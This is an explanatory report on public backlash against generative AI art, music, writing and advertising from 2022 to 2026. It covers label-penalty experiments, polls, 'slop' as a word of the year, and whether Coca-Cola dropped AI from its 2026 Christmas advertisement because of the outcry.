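# Cultural backlash against generative AI and its effects on companies, law and adoption

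## What counts as a backlash against generative AI, and what counts as an effect?

Generative AI is software that produces new pictures, video, music, speech or text on request. Three image generators, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, reached the general public in 2022, and the chatbot ChatGPT followed at the end of that November. Since then, people have repeatedly reacted angrily to particular works made with these tools, including a prize-winning picture, a fake Drake song and several Christmas advertisements. Over the same period, companies, unions and legislatures have written many new rules about AI. The anger sometimes caused these rules, as press coverage often assumes, but showing this requires a clear idea of what a backlash is and what evidence would link one to a later decision.

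### How a prompt becomes a work

Developers train image generators on an enormous number of captioned pictures, mostly copied from the web. The most common method is diffusion. In training, a program gradually adds random noise to each picture until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to estimate the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, a user types a request, or prompt, such as "a snowy village at dusk with a red lorry". The program starts from pure noise, uses the model's estimate to remove some of it in a way that fits the prompt, and repeats this until a picture appears. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so users often run a prompt many times and keep the result they like best.

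Video generators commonly do the same across many frames at once. Chatbots instead predict the next word fragment from everything written so far, add it to the text, and repeat. Music generators draw on both methods. After its general training, a voice-cloning program needs a short recording of a person, and can then read any text aloud in that person's voice.

Users of generative AI do very different amounts of the work, from typing a line and posting the first result to spending weeks selecting, repainting and editing. People describe both results as "made by AI", and a surprising number of disputes are about how much of the work the user did.

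### Four kinds of objection

A backlash episode is a burst of public hostility, over days or weeks, aimed at one identifiable use of generative AI. The definition excludes both the general unease that pollsters measure and long organised campaigns such as the Hollywood strikes of 2023, in which unions had bargaining demands ready before they walked out. Such campaigns can change a great deal, so they are worth separating from backlash episodes.

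The complaints in these episodes fall into four kinds. One is that the work looks ugly, generic or uncanny. In a fairly pure example from Britain in December 2026, visitors and designers complained about AI pictures on posters, menus and leaflets at Christmas markets, most noticeably in Belfast and Manchester. The critics found the posters poor and all alike, and felt that shops and cafés were losing their individual character, according to a summary of a *Telegraph* report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва.

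An origin-based objection is that a work is worth less because no person made it, regardless of how it looks. For example, after Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022 with a picture generated in Midjourney, critics objected to how it was made.

The consent-based objection is that somebody took a person's work, voice or face without permission. In April 2023, for example, an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd without their consent. The job-based objection is that AI takes paid work from people. Illustrators raised it in June 2023, when Marvel's television series *Secret Invasion* opened with AI-made credits.

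Few episodes are as clear-cut as these examples suggest. In September 2025 a production company presented Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-made figure that looks like a real person but copies no particular one. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA replied with a short statement that raised three of the four objections. It said that the developers had trained the software on performers' work without permission, that the figure had no life experience or emotion to draw on, and that it would put actors out of work.

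The backlash mixes objections about consent, jobs and ugliness, and the differences matter because each objection leads to different remedies. A legislature can forbid copying a singer's voice, and a union can bargain over who gets hired, but legislatures don't ban ugly images. So when a law follows a month of complaints of every kind, the complaints about consent and jobs are its likelier causes. The complaints about ugliness may only have drawn press coverage, though that could still matter because legislators have limited time. It is harder to tell why a company withdraws an advertisement. Its managers may be embarrassed by how it looks, afraid of a lawsuit, or in the middle of talks with a union, and attributing the decision to "backlash" doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

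Better tools also affect the four objections differently. They weaken the look-based objection by removing errors such as extra fingers and melting faces, but leave the origin-based one unchanged. They strengthen the consent-based objection, because copying a voice without permission is more serious when the copy is more convincing. Hostility based mainly on look and origin is an aesthetic backlash, and its strength is much more doubtful than that of hostility in general.

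### The main episodes, 2022 to 2026

Each of the following outcries drew attention well beyond the trade it concerned. The list is selective and tilted towards the English-speaking world. It is also biased because it includes only uses of AI that angered people, while a great many AI-made pictures, songs and advertisements caused no outcry.

- August 2022: Jason Allen wins a Colorado State Fair art prize with a Midjourney picture.
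- December 2022: Artists fill the portfolio site ArtStation with "No to AI" images, in protest at AI pictures there.
- April 2023: "Heart on My Sleeve" imitates Drake and the Weeknd.
- June 2023: *Secret Invasion* opens with AI-made credits.
- January 2024: Players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* spot signs of AI in a promotional picture from its publisher.
- January 2024: Sexually explicit fake pictures of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X.
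- May 2024: Scarlett Johansson objects to a ChatGPT voice that resembles the actor's own.
- November 2024: Coca-Cola releases an AI-made Christmas advertisement, and another a year later.
- March 2025: ChatGPT users flood social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli.
- September 2025: A production company presents the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood.
- October 2025: Users of OpenAI's video app Sora make clips of celebrities and dead public figures.
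- December 2025: McDonald's in the Netherlands runs an AI-made Christmas advertisement.
- February 2026: A clip from Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, shows Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt.
- December 2026: AI pictures decorate British Christmas markets, shops and cafés.

### How "slop" became a common word

"Slop" became the popular insult for low-quality AI-made content produced in bulk. In the 1700s the word meant soft mud, and it later came to mean anything of little value (Furman, 2025, *Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025 is AI 'slop'*). Internet users were already using it for AI output when the programmer Simon Willison argued in a May 2024 blog post for adopting it, like "spam", as a short, rude name for unrequested content. Newspapers began using it within weeks. It was a contender for Oxford's word of the year that autumn but lost to "brain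 rot" (Willison, 2025, *2025 Word of the Year*).

Several organizations chose "slop" or "AI slop" as their word of the year for 2025, though Oxford, Cambridge and Collins did not. The editors of Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop" in November 2025, and the public picked the same phrase in a separate vote, according to The New Daily's *Macquarie's word of the year is a load of slop* (2025). The Economist chose "slop", as Language Log's post *Slop* reported, and so did the American dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster in December. In January 2026 more than three hundred people at a meeting of the American Dialect Society, a body of language scholars, chose "slop" as the society's word for 2025. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, points out that "AI slop" was among the society's nominees for 2024, and that a year later "slop" could stand alone because people took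 the AI for granted. The word's meaning has since begun to broaden. The American Name Society's notice *"Slop" is the American Dialect Society's 2025 Word of the Year* adds that speakers now combine it with other words to describe anything of little value that is mass-produced, whether or not AI made it.

Merriam-Webster defines "slop" as low-quality digital content that somebody has produced with AI, usually in quantity. Macquarie's definition adds that the content often contains errors and that the user did not ask for it. Neither definition mentions consent or jobs. Under both, a carefully finished AI film is not slop, and neither is a bad film shot with a camera, although many people use the word for both careful and careless AI work.

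The choices for 2026 are more varied.

| Chooser | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | rage bait | slopaganda |
| Cambridge | parasocial | human |
| Collins | vibe coding | mogging |
| Macquarie | AI slop | pervert glasses |
| Merriam-Webster | slop | pending in early December |
| American Dialect Society | slop | vote due in January 2027 |

Cambridge Dictionary (2026) announced "human" as its word of the year on 18 November, as a sign of renewed appreciation for "human creativity, connection and authenticity" in a world full of AI. That comes close to an origin-based objection restated as praise. The dictionary's lexicographer, Colin McIntosh, gave a rather different reason in ABC News' *Cambridge Dictionary chooses 'human' as word of the year* (2026), an Associated Press story that called the choice "a backlash of sorts". His concern was less about art than about what people may lose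 when they outsource their thinking, and he mentioned mathematicians and teachers of young children.

*Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (Heaton, 2026) defines the word, a blend of "slop" and "propaganda", as poor-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and spread widely online. Writers coined it in the 1920s for shoddy or thoughtless work, and three academics gave it the modern sense at the end of 2025. Furman had already described an early example without using the word. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, defended military action in Venezuela by posting a picture of Franklin, a cartoon turtle for preschoolers, as a grenade-wielding fighter. Heaton reports that the word's relative frequency rose 1,300% in a year, which must be partly because the word was so rare before.

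Collins Dictionary's words of the year for 2025 and 2026 are not evidence of mounting disgust with AI. "Vibe coding", the 2025 choice, means writing software with AI's help, which plenty of people do happily. "Mogging", the 2026 choice, is slang for outshining someone and has nothing to do with AI (ABC News, *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year*, 2026). Macquarie's winner, "pervert glasses", is an insult for smart glasses, so it expresses hostility to a gadget rather than to AI-made culture (Euronews, *'Pervert glasses' named Word of the Year by Macquarie dictionary*, 24 November 2026).

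None of these choices is strong evidence of what the public feels. Merriam-Webster's editors choose by consensus after looking at which words have risen in searches and in use. Oxford's experts weighed their language data against a public vote and public comment. Dictionary publishers also benefit from the publicity. People who look up "slop" may simply want to know what it means. Merriam-Webster's president, Greg Barlow, took the rise in searches to mean that people want things that are real, and called "slop" "almost a defiant word", but in the same interview he said that people find AI fascinating as well as annoying. The dictionaries' choices do show that by the end of 2025 a complaint about AI-made content had a name that almost any English speaker online would recognise.

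### How to tell whether an outcry changed anything

Five questions help to decide whether, and how much, an outcry contributed to a later change. For example, a toy company might drop AI pictures from its packaging a month after customers mocked them, or a state might pass a law on voice cloning in the year after a fake song appeared.

1. What did the decision-maker say? A statement that ties the change to the complaints is the best single piece of evidence, though managers may credit their customers in order to look attentive, or give some technical reason in order not to look weak. Journalists often supply the link themselves. Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026), in the Spanish trade press, puts the absence of AI from Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement that year down to the public's lukewarm response to the previous two. The Coca-Cola executive whom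 the article quotes talks about traditions and surprises and does not mention AI.
2. How soon did the change follow? For a company, days or weeks are suggestive. For a law, great speed can point the other way, since a bill that passes a fortnight after an outcry almost certainly existed before it.
3. Was the change already planned? Dated documents settle this better than recollections do: a draft bill, a union's list of demands, a contract clause from the year before.
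4. Who else wanted it? Record labels, actors' unions and publishers have lawyers, lobbyists and money at stake, and they go on pressing after the public has moved on to something else.
5. Did places without the outcry do the same? If companies or countries that never had the row adopted the same rule at about the same time, the row was probably not needed. This is the hardest of the five to apply, because an online outcry rarely stays in one country.

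The answers lead to one of three verdicts. A direct effect is a change that the decision-maker ties to the outcry, or that follows it closely with no better explanation. The toy company's replacement of the pictures would count if it came within the week, along with an apology to customers. A contributing effect is a change that an organised group already sought and that the outcry made easier or faster. The voice-cloning law would count if singers' representatives had been asking for it for years and the fake song finally got lawmakers to listen. The verdict is "no shown effect" if the change was already under way or if nothing changed.

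That last verdict is deliberately worded with caution. Some real effects leave no trace, because a studio that drops an AI project for fear of ridicule may not announce it. It is just as easy to count an effect that didn't happen, because a company that stops mentioning its AI tools after an outcry but keeps using them looks, from the outside, much like one that gave them up.

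## What do people object to in AI-made work?

Angry comment threads seldom show whether people dislike how a work looks or the fact that a machine made it, because the same person often complains about both. Psychologists can separate the two objections by controlling what people see and what they know about its maker, and have mostly used two experimental designs to do so.

In a label experiment, researchers ask everybody to rate the same picture or story. They tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did, sometimes falsely, so any difference between the groups' ratings comes from what people believe about its origin.

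In a hidden-authorship experiment, people rate a mix of unlabeled human-made and AI-made works, and often guess who made each one. If they disliked the look of AI-made work, they would rate it lower even without knowing what it was. The weakness of this design is that the results depend on which works are chosen. A test full of distorted faces would come out very differently from one full of the best pictures that AI users can produce.

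### The same work under two labels

Label experiments measure the label penalty, the fall in liking, trust or clicks when people learn that AI made a work. In the first experiment of *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 pictures, half of them randomly labelled as AI-made. The AI label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.51. Cohen's d divides a difference by how much it varies, so a small drop that most people share can still count as a moderate effect. The drop was largest for how expensive the pictures seemed. It shrank considerably when people did not have to compare human and AI work directly, according to *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, which covers the same research.

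Experiments with other works and larger groups have had the same result. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made because they thought it less creative and felt less awe. Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes played people eight pieces of music, four by human composers and four by a program called AIVA, and varied the labels. Listeners imagined fewer and duller stories to the pieces labelled "AI", whether a human or AIVA had composed them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

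*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports by far the largest test: 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024, mostly using poems and stories from ChatGPT. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average when readers thought AI was involved, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an announcement from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. A story that would otherwise earn 5 out of 7 would drop to about 4.7.

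In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers then tried to remove the penalty by switching between poetry and prose, replacing human characters with aliens and robots, having people read articles about how capable AI was, and giving the software a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced it. Readers were just as harsh when told that a person had written the story with AI as a tool, even though some of the stories in those tests were award-winning human work. Of the explanations the researchers measured, perceived authenticity best accounted for the penalty, ahead of effort and emotional depth.

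*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no statistically reliable penalty for AI authorship, but its sample was too small to detect one of the size found in the larger project. The study gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both by Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no name, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. The gap between the human name and Claude's is about 4%, close to the larger project's 6.2%, so the result is better read as a small penalty than as none. However, a penalty for AI authorship does not easily explain why the unlabelled stories scored lowest.

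The labels did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write, with average guesses of about 148 minutes for the human author and 6 for Claude. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was labelled as Claude's, but this difference disappeared among readers who liked AI. About one in seven of the original 300 participants could not correctly say afterwards who the supposed author was, so people can miss even a label directly above a text.

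*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis pooling many earlier experiments, found that an AI label had a moderate negative effect on how much meaning people saw in a picture and a small negative effect on how much they liked it. The label also had a small effect on how people judged colour and brightness. The results differed so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people look at art. In *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), de Rooij adds that many of the experimenters presented AI as an independent artist, which is not how most artists use it and may have provoked a stronger reaction.

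Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pool 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people across two decades. They argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The average penalty in their data fell from 0.42 standard deviations in 2015–2019 to 0.12 from 2020 onwards. Most of these experiments tested algorithms that give advice or make decisions, so the decline is weak evidence about attitudes to AI-made art.

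### The AI Art Turing Test

In the autumn of 2024 Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, and asked readers to sort the human-made ones from the AI-made. Human artists had made 24 of them, all well regarded, ranging from panel paintings of the 1400s to recent digital illustrations. The other 26 came from people who make AI art, and Alexander had screened out pictures with obvious defects such as garbled text or malformed hands. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyses the full set of answers.

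In a test of whether people could tell AI-made pictures from human-made ones, the median of 11,123 participants got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. Participants mistook 42% of the AI-made pictures for human work and 37% of the human-made ones for AI work. They could also name a favourite, and the most popular was an AI-made picture, *Riverside Cafe*. AI-made pictures were 55.6% of the favourites but 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged, so at least with pictures of this standard, their looks did not put people off.

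Chen and colleagues found that people were more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite. Respondents judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged those same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Some people may say "human" more readily than others, and some pictures may look more human to everyone. After the researchers adjusted for both, the gap was 22.1 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4).

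Respondents also rated AI art "on an artistic level" on a five-point scale. The two ends of the scale compare as follows.

| | Most negative about AI art | Most positive about AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Believed that their AI-made favourite was human-made | 80% | 56% |
| Chose an AI-made favourite and believed it human-made | 37% | 34% |
| Pictures identified correctly | 64% | 60% |

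Among the people who most disliked AI art, 47% of favourite pictures were AI-made, compared with about 52% if they had picked at random. They were slightly better than the enthusiasts at telling AI-made pictures from human-made ones in general, but not at identifying the AI-made picture they loved most, which four in five of them credited to a person. This is partly because they chose AI-made pictures that looked human to everybody, but they were also 8.9 percentage points more likely than the enthusiasts to call the same picture human.

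The participants were readers of one blog who volunteered for a quiz, so the percentages don't represent the public. They also gave their opinion of AI art after the test, and looking at 50 pictures could have changed it.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in poetry, using data from an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. In it, 230 people read ten poems, five by poets such as Chaucer and Dickinson and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in other poets' styles. They rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. On a seven-point scale for quality, the AI's poems averaged 5.30 and the poets' averaged 4.18. Yet for each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that the reader would call it human was 11.5 percentage points higher, whether or not a human had written it.

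Another 466 people in that experiment read the poems with labels. Those who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 of a point higher than those who believed an AI program had written them. That label penalty is far larger than 6.2%, but some of it must be due to the poets' reputations. Readers who saw no labels rated the poems they took for human work 0.89 of a point higher than those they took for AI work, so suspecting AI authorship goes with about as large a drop in rating as an explicit label.

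Smaller tests also found that people often like unlabelled AI work at least as much as human work. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred the AI-made pictures, and a separate group picked out the AI-made picture in each pair more often than chance. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, by Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto, people liked the AI-made images more but could not reliably tell which they were. Chen and colleagues report that the same 201 people gave lower ratings to images they believed were AI-made.

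The music streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell fully AI-made songs from human ones. The polling firm Ipsos had played each of them two AI-made clips and one human-made clip (Oman Observer, *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing*, 2025). If passing meant sorting all three clips correctly, somebody guessing at random would pass one time in eight. A 3% pass rate is well below that, which suggests that these clips misled people, but the result covers only three clips.

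### Why people credit their favourites to humans

Chen and colleagues offer four explanations for the link between liking a work and believing a person made it, but they can't fully separate these explanations with the answers they have.

One explanation is that suspecting a person painted a picture makes people enjoy it more, just as a label would. If so, the link between belief and enjoyment should be stronger among people who care more about human authorship, and it was. The extra enjoyment was 24.8 points among those most negative about AI art and 16.6 among the most positive. The poetry figures also fit this explanation, since the gap associated with readers' own beliefs was about as large as the one that labels caused.

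Enjoyment may also shape belief. People moved by a picture may conclude that a mind with something to say made it. This would explain why the link remains, at 16.6 points, even among enthusiasts, who have no aversion to AI art for the belief to trigger. Some respondents gave this reason explicitly. But only 1.7% of the written explanations for pictures mentioned merit such as beauty or soul, while 13.9% mentioned technical cues such as hands and errors.

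A viewer might also notice something in a particular picture that raises both judgements. Recognising a famous painting would do this, but Chen and colleagues largely ruled this out, because the link was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before and for AI-made works. They could not rule out that a sense of the artist's intention raises both judgements. Finally, people may like their answers to agree with one another. In an earlier experiment, researchers found the link whichever order they asked the questions in, as this explanation predicts.

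Chen and colleagues propose telling the first two explanations apart by reminding some viewers of an irrelevant source of their good mood. The reminder should lead people who treat pleasure as evidence of human work to trust that pleasure less and call fewer of their favourites human, but it should hardly affect people whose beliefs about origin drive their pleasure. Until somebody runs that experiment, the safest reading is that people's enjoyment of a work is linked to whether they think a human made it. A person who says "I can tell it's AI, it has no soul" may have disliked the work first and then concluded that AI made it.

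### "AI-generated" as an insult

Amazon reviews provide evidence from outside the laboratory, since reviewers write unprompted and have usually paid for the book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. An AI model scored how strongly each review alleged AI authorship, and Dibia checked every flagged review by hand. Only 38 reviews (4.4%) were counted as clear allegations, and two of those turned out not to be about AI. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that represents only 13 reviews of three titles. It was 5.7% for gardening and 0.8% for American history.

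Some accusations can't be true because the books are too old. One reviewer complained in 2024 that AI had generated most of a book published in 2018, and another thought in 2025 that a 2019 book read as if its author had copied it from ChatGPT. Seven of the 36 genuine accusations came with no evidence. One buyer of a computer security guide suggested that it was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". Such reviewers mostly use "AI-generated" to mean that a book is formulaic.

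Some people pointed to specific flaws. Buyers of one gardening guide reported that its photographs showed the wrong plants and that its author seemed not to exist. A colouring book contained a figure with leaves growing out of its head. Reviewers who alleged AI authorship complained much more than other critical reviewers about shallow content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation (d = 0.78).

Readers were quicker to blame AI when a book's subject brought it to mind. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallowness, 13.0% also alleged AI authorship if the book was about AI, against 4.4% if it was about history, gardening or self-help. Books about AI may well contain more AI text, so correct accusations could explain some of the difference. Still, these reviewers often seem to have been disappointed first and to have blamed AI second, the reverse of what happened with the favourite pictures.

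The suspicion did not visibly hurt sales. Books with at least one accusation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 and the others 7.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The most accused book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its most prominent critical reviews alleged AI authorship. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so the sample would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the list.

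Dibia also cites a 2026 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran AI-detection software on 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales. Novels with substantial AI text sold at commercial scale and took top positions from novels without any. None of the novels with AI text carried a disclosure, so the sales show that readers will pay for the text, but not whether they would have paid had they known.

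### What people tell pollsters

Opinion polls measure stated dislike, which is what people say they feel or would do. This can differ a good deal from revealed dislike, which shows in their choices, ratings and purchases. The most useful poll is Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. It asked people to imagine a painting they really liked, and then to imagine learning that AI had made it. This wording makes the poll useful because it separates objections to a work's origin from objections to how it looks.

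If they learned that AI had made a painting, 49% of Americans would like it less and 48% would not change their view. For a song, 38% would like it less and 58% would not change their view. For a news article that had informed them, 56% would like it less. Young adults were much more negative than older people. Among adults under 30, 66% would like the painting less and 53% would like the song less, compared with 36% and 26% of those aged 65 and over.

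In De Rooij's pooled experiments, by contrast, older participants showed the stronger bias. The experiments predate late 2024, and young people may have become more negative about AI since. Or young adults may hold firmer opinions about AI art, having argued about it online, without rating pictures labelled as AI-made more harshly than older adults do. No study seems to have measured both opinions and ratings in the same people.

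British poll results look harsher, though they measure willingness to watch or read. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov found that 53% of 2,035 adults in Great Britain would not engage with video content they knew AI had helped create, while 26% would. Their worries included authenticity (67%), misleading content (62%), job losses (62%), the quality of the material (51%) and ethics (50%). More people worried about authenticity than about quality, though "authenticity" can cover both soulless art and fakery. In another YouGov poll, 72% of Britons said they would be less likely to read an article partly written by AI, and 3% said they would be more likely.

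People objected most to advertisements with AI-made actors. In July 2026 YouGov found that 76% of Britons who had seen such advertisements disliked them, and 68% found the actors less convincing than human ones. Among all respondents, 78% would trust a brand less for using such actors, and young people were again slightly more likely to say so than older people (83% to 74%).

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 42% of American respondents thought AI had harmed creative culture and 32% thought it had helped, a narrower margin than the tone of the backlash suggests. Americans were more doubtful about quality in a separate YouGov poll, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, with 42% rating AI worse than people at making visual art and 20% rating it better. For television scripts, the figures were 48% and 14%.

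These answers may not predict behaviour well, partly because people overrate their ability to act on them. In April 2026, 31% of Americans said in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) that they could always or usually tell a real photograph from an AI-made image. In October 2025, 41% said in YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) that they would spot an AI-generated character in a live-action film. The art test scores give little support to this confidence, so people who vow never to watch AI-made content can only keep that vow if somebody labels it.

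### Do better tools answer the complaint?

Critics of AI-made work can fairly reply to the hidden-authorship tests that the flaws they complain about are real. The wrong plants in the gardening guide, for example, are a defect whether a person or an AI put them there. Alexander removed pictures with mangled hands before the test began, so its results apply to careful AI work, which hardly anyone who complains about slop has in mind.

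For single works, better tools have already weakened this complaint. The poems that readers preferred to Dickinson's came from ChatGPT 3.5, a model several generations old. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners did no better than chance at telling an AI-made song from an unrelated human one. They could tell the difference only when the two songs were very similar, which lets a listener focus on cues such as synthetic-sounding vocals. Dibia, however, cites research in which people who write with chatbots every day identified AI-written articles with high accuracy. This ability may not last. In another experiment that Dibia cites, leading detection programs caught 97% of ordinary AI prose but only 3% of the output of a model further trained on one author's books.

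People also object to sameness, which is harder to fix. A viewer who sees one generic picture in a quiz will probably rate it as pleasant, but visitors to British Christmas markets were objecting to many posters in the same style. Experimenters who show people one work at a time can't detect that complaint, and better tools may make it worse by making competent, similar pictures even cheaper to produce.

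Better tools have not obviously softened people's objections to work simply for being made by AI. Ipsos has asked Americans for a couple of years whether they want humans or AI to make what they read and watch. Its *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* reports little change, with about three in four still wanting humans to make news and entertainment. General unease about AI has grown, with Pew Research Center finding in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

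People give some credit for human effort in AI-made work, at least when asked in the abstract. Béchard and Kreiman's small survey of 150 Americans, *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, found that 42% would call somebody who uses AI an artist only if that person gave it significant guidance, while 31% would not do so at all. Raj and colleagues' readers, who were given an actual story, gave no such credit for collaboration.

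As AI-made work loses its telltale flaws, people have less evidence to go on and can suspect anyone of using AI. In Dibia's sample, all six accusations of AI use against computer security books were about guides to a professional exam, and four were about the same book, from an established publisher. Such guides follow the published exam objectives, so they would seem formulaic whoever wrote them.

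## Did the outcry over AI advertisements change what advertisers do?

Advertisers have more reason than most to care whether people dislike AI-made work, because they spend money to win the public's goodwill and constantly measure it. They can also pull an ad in an afternoon without asking a legislature, a union or a court, so if an outcry can change anything quickly, it should be able to change advertising.

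Coca-Cola made Christmas films with AI two years in a row, but the trade press reports that it then made its 2026 film without AI.

### Coca-Cola's three Christmases

Coca-Cola's best-known Christmas film, "Holidays Are Coming", dates from 1995 and shows a convoy of lit red lorries in the snow. Pratik Thakar, the company's head of generative AI, told Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* that Coca-Cola had used the film regularly in Britain and wanted a version for the rest of the world. In June 2024 it gave the same brief to three small studios, Secret Level, Silverside AI and Wild Card, and by October it had three films. Each studio put about 15 to 20 people on the work. They took the story from the 1995 film, generated pictures and video with several AI tools, chose shots and rewrote the prompts for those that came out badly. Musicians and singers re-recorded the song.

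Coca-Cola had tried to head off the objection about consent. It told the studios not to ask the models for, for example, Christmas lights like those in a particular Disney film, and to tune the models on its own pictures of lorries and polar bears instead. One of the films shows real people. Thakar said that they had consented and that the company had paid them, though less than for an ordinary shoot.

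Comments under the YouTube video were still largely negative, and one of the most popular called it "the most soulless commercial possible", according to MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*. Coca-Cola then hid the comments. Artists and advertising workers attacked the film on LinkedIn and X. Thakar thought the anger came mostly from creative agencies nervous about AI disrupting their business, and said that next time the company would explain sooner how much human work had gone in. This explanation suited Coca-Cola, because it reduced the complaint to job worries among people the company no longer needed to hire in such numbers.

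Zevia, a small Coca-Cola rival that sells sugar-free soda, took advantage of the backlash with a 30-second parody showing Santa Claus on a drone, a polar bear eating the presents, and a couple with Christmas lights for teeth enjoying an "artificial soda". Zevia also used AI to make its film, and viewers loved it, according to WVU Marketing Communications (2024). Some of the hostility to Coca-Cola's film was evidently about the sincerity of its Christmas message, since people enjoyed ugly AI pictures that were meant as a joke.

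Coca-Cola used AI again in November 2025, releasing two new remakes by Secret Level and Silverside AI. It put AI in the headline of its announcement, *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025). It also released "A Holiday Memory", a more conventional film about a busy mother preparing for the holidays. *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola’s Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash* (Mondal, 2025) reported that five specialists refined 70,000 clips in 30 days for one of the remakes.

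Complaints about uncanny faces did, however, have a direct effect on what the AI drew. Coca-Cola's 2025 film replaced the glossy, vacant-looking people of 2024 with animated animals, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola seems to have learnt its lesson from the 2024 Christmas ad* (2025). Coca-Cola said it had made changes after the previous year's criticism, and MediaPost's *What Marketers Can Learn From Backlash To Coke AI Ads* (2025) lists the animals among them. The animals were not entirely new, because the 2024 films had already used them in place of children, whom Coca-Cola's marketing policy keeps out of its advertisements.

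The new version drew more complaints, for instance that the lorries looked different from shot to shot. Islam ElDessouky, who runs Coca-Cola's creative strategy, told Food Dive that the film was among the best-testing advertisements in the company's history, that most people "do not necessarily look behind the technology", and that the company would "keep going at it".

Coca-Cola apparently did not use AI in its 2026 holiday campaign, "Enjoy Joy", which shows families and friends cooking, eating and celebrating together. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) presents the campaign as a turn away from AI after the backlash, and *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays* (Crawford, 2026) calls the return to live action a notable change of direction. Coca-Cola's own announcement, *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026),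 gave no reason for the change and did not mention AI.

### Why did Coca-Cola drop the AI remake?

Backlash is the obvious explanation and may well be right, but one alternative is that Coca-Cola picked a subject for which it had never meant to use AI. Thakar told Digiday in November 2024, before the company had time to change course, that AI suits fantasy and that Coca-Cola would film real people when it needed "real humans eating a family meal". The 2026 film shows more or less that.

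A preference for filming real families could explain the new film, but it does not explain why there was no AI-made lorry film in 2026, since Coca-Cola had run one alongside a conventional family film in 2025. Two winters of ridicule probably played some part in its absence.

There may also be more ordinary explanations. The 2025 campaign was global and global executives spoke for it, whereas the 2026 announcement covers the United States and quotes a vice-president of Coca-Cola North America. The lead agency also changed, and new teams often want a new film. Marketing Dive reported at the time that VML led the 2025 campaign, and Reason Why reported that Ogilvy led "Enjoy Joy", though WPP owns both agencies. The company may also have thought that a third remake of the same 1995 advertisement would bore viewers.

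Coca-Cola is very unlikely to have retreated from AI in general, because it used AI to advertise another of its drinks. On 24 August 2026, its Fanta brand launched a Halloween campaign with a trailer about four horror characters. Fanta's partner was GRAiL, which Marketing-Interactive's *Can AI help Fanta build the next horror universe?* describes as an AI entertainment studio. Engage's *Fanta vuole fare di Halloween il suo Natale* (2026) reports that the campaign covered 50 markets and used AI to support the creative work.

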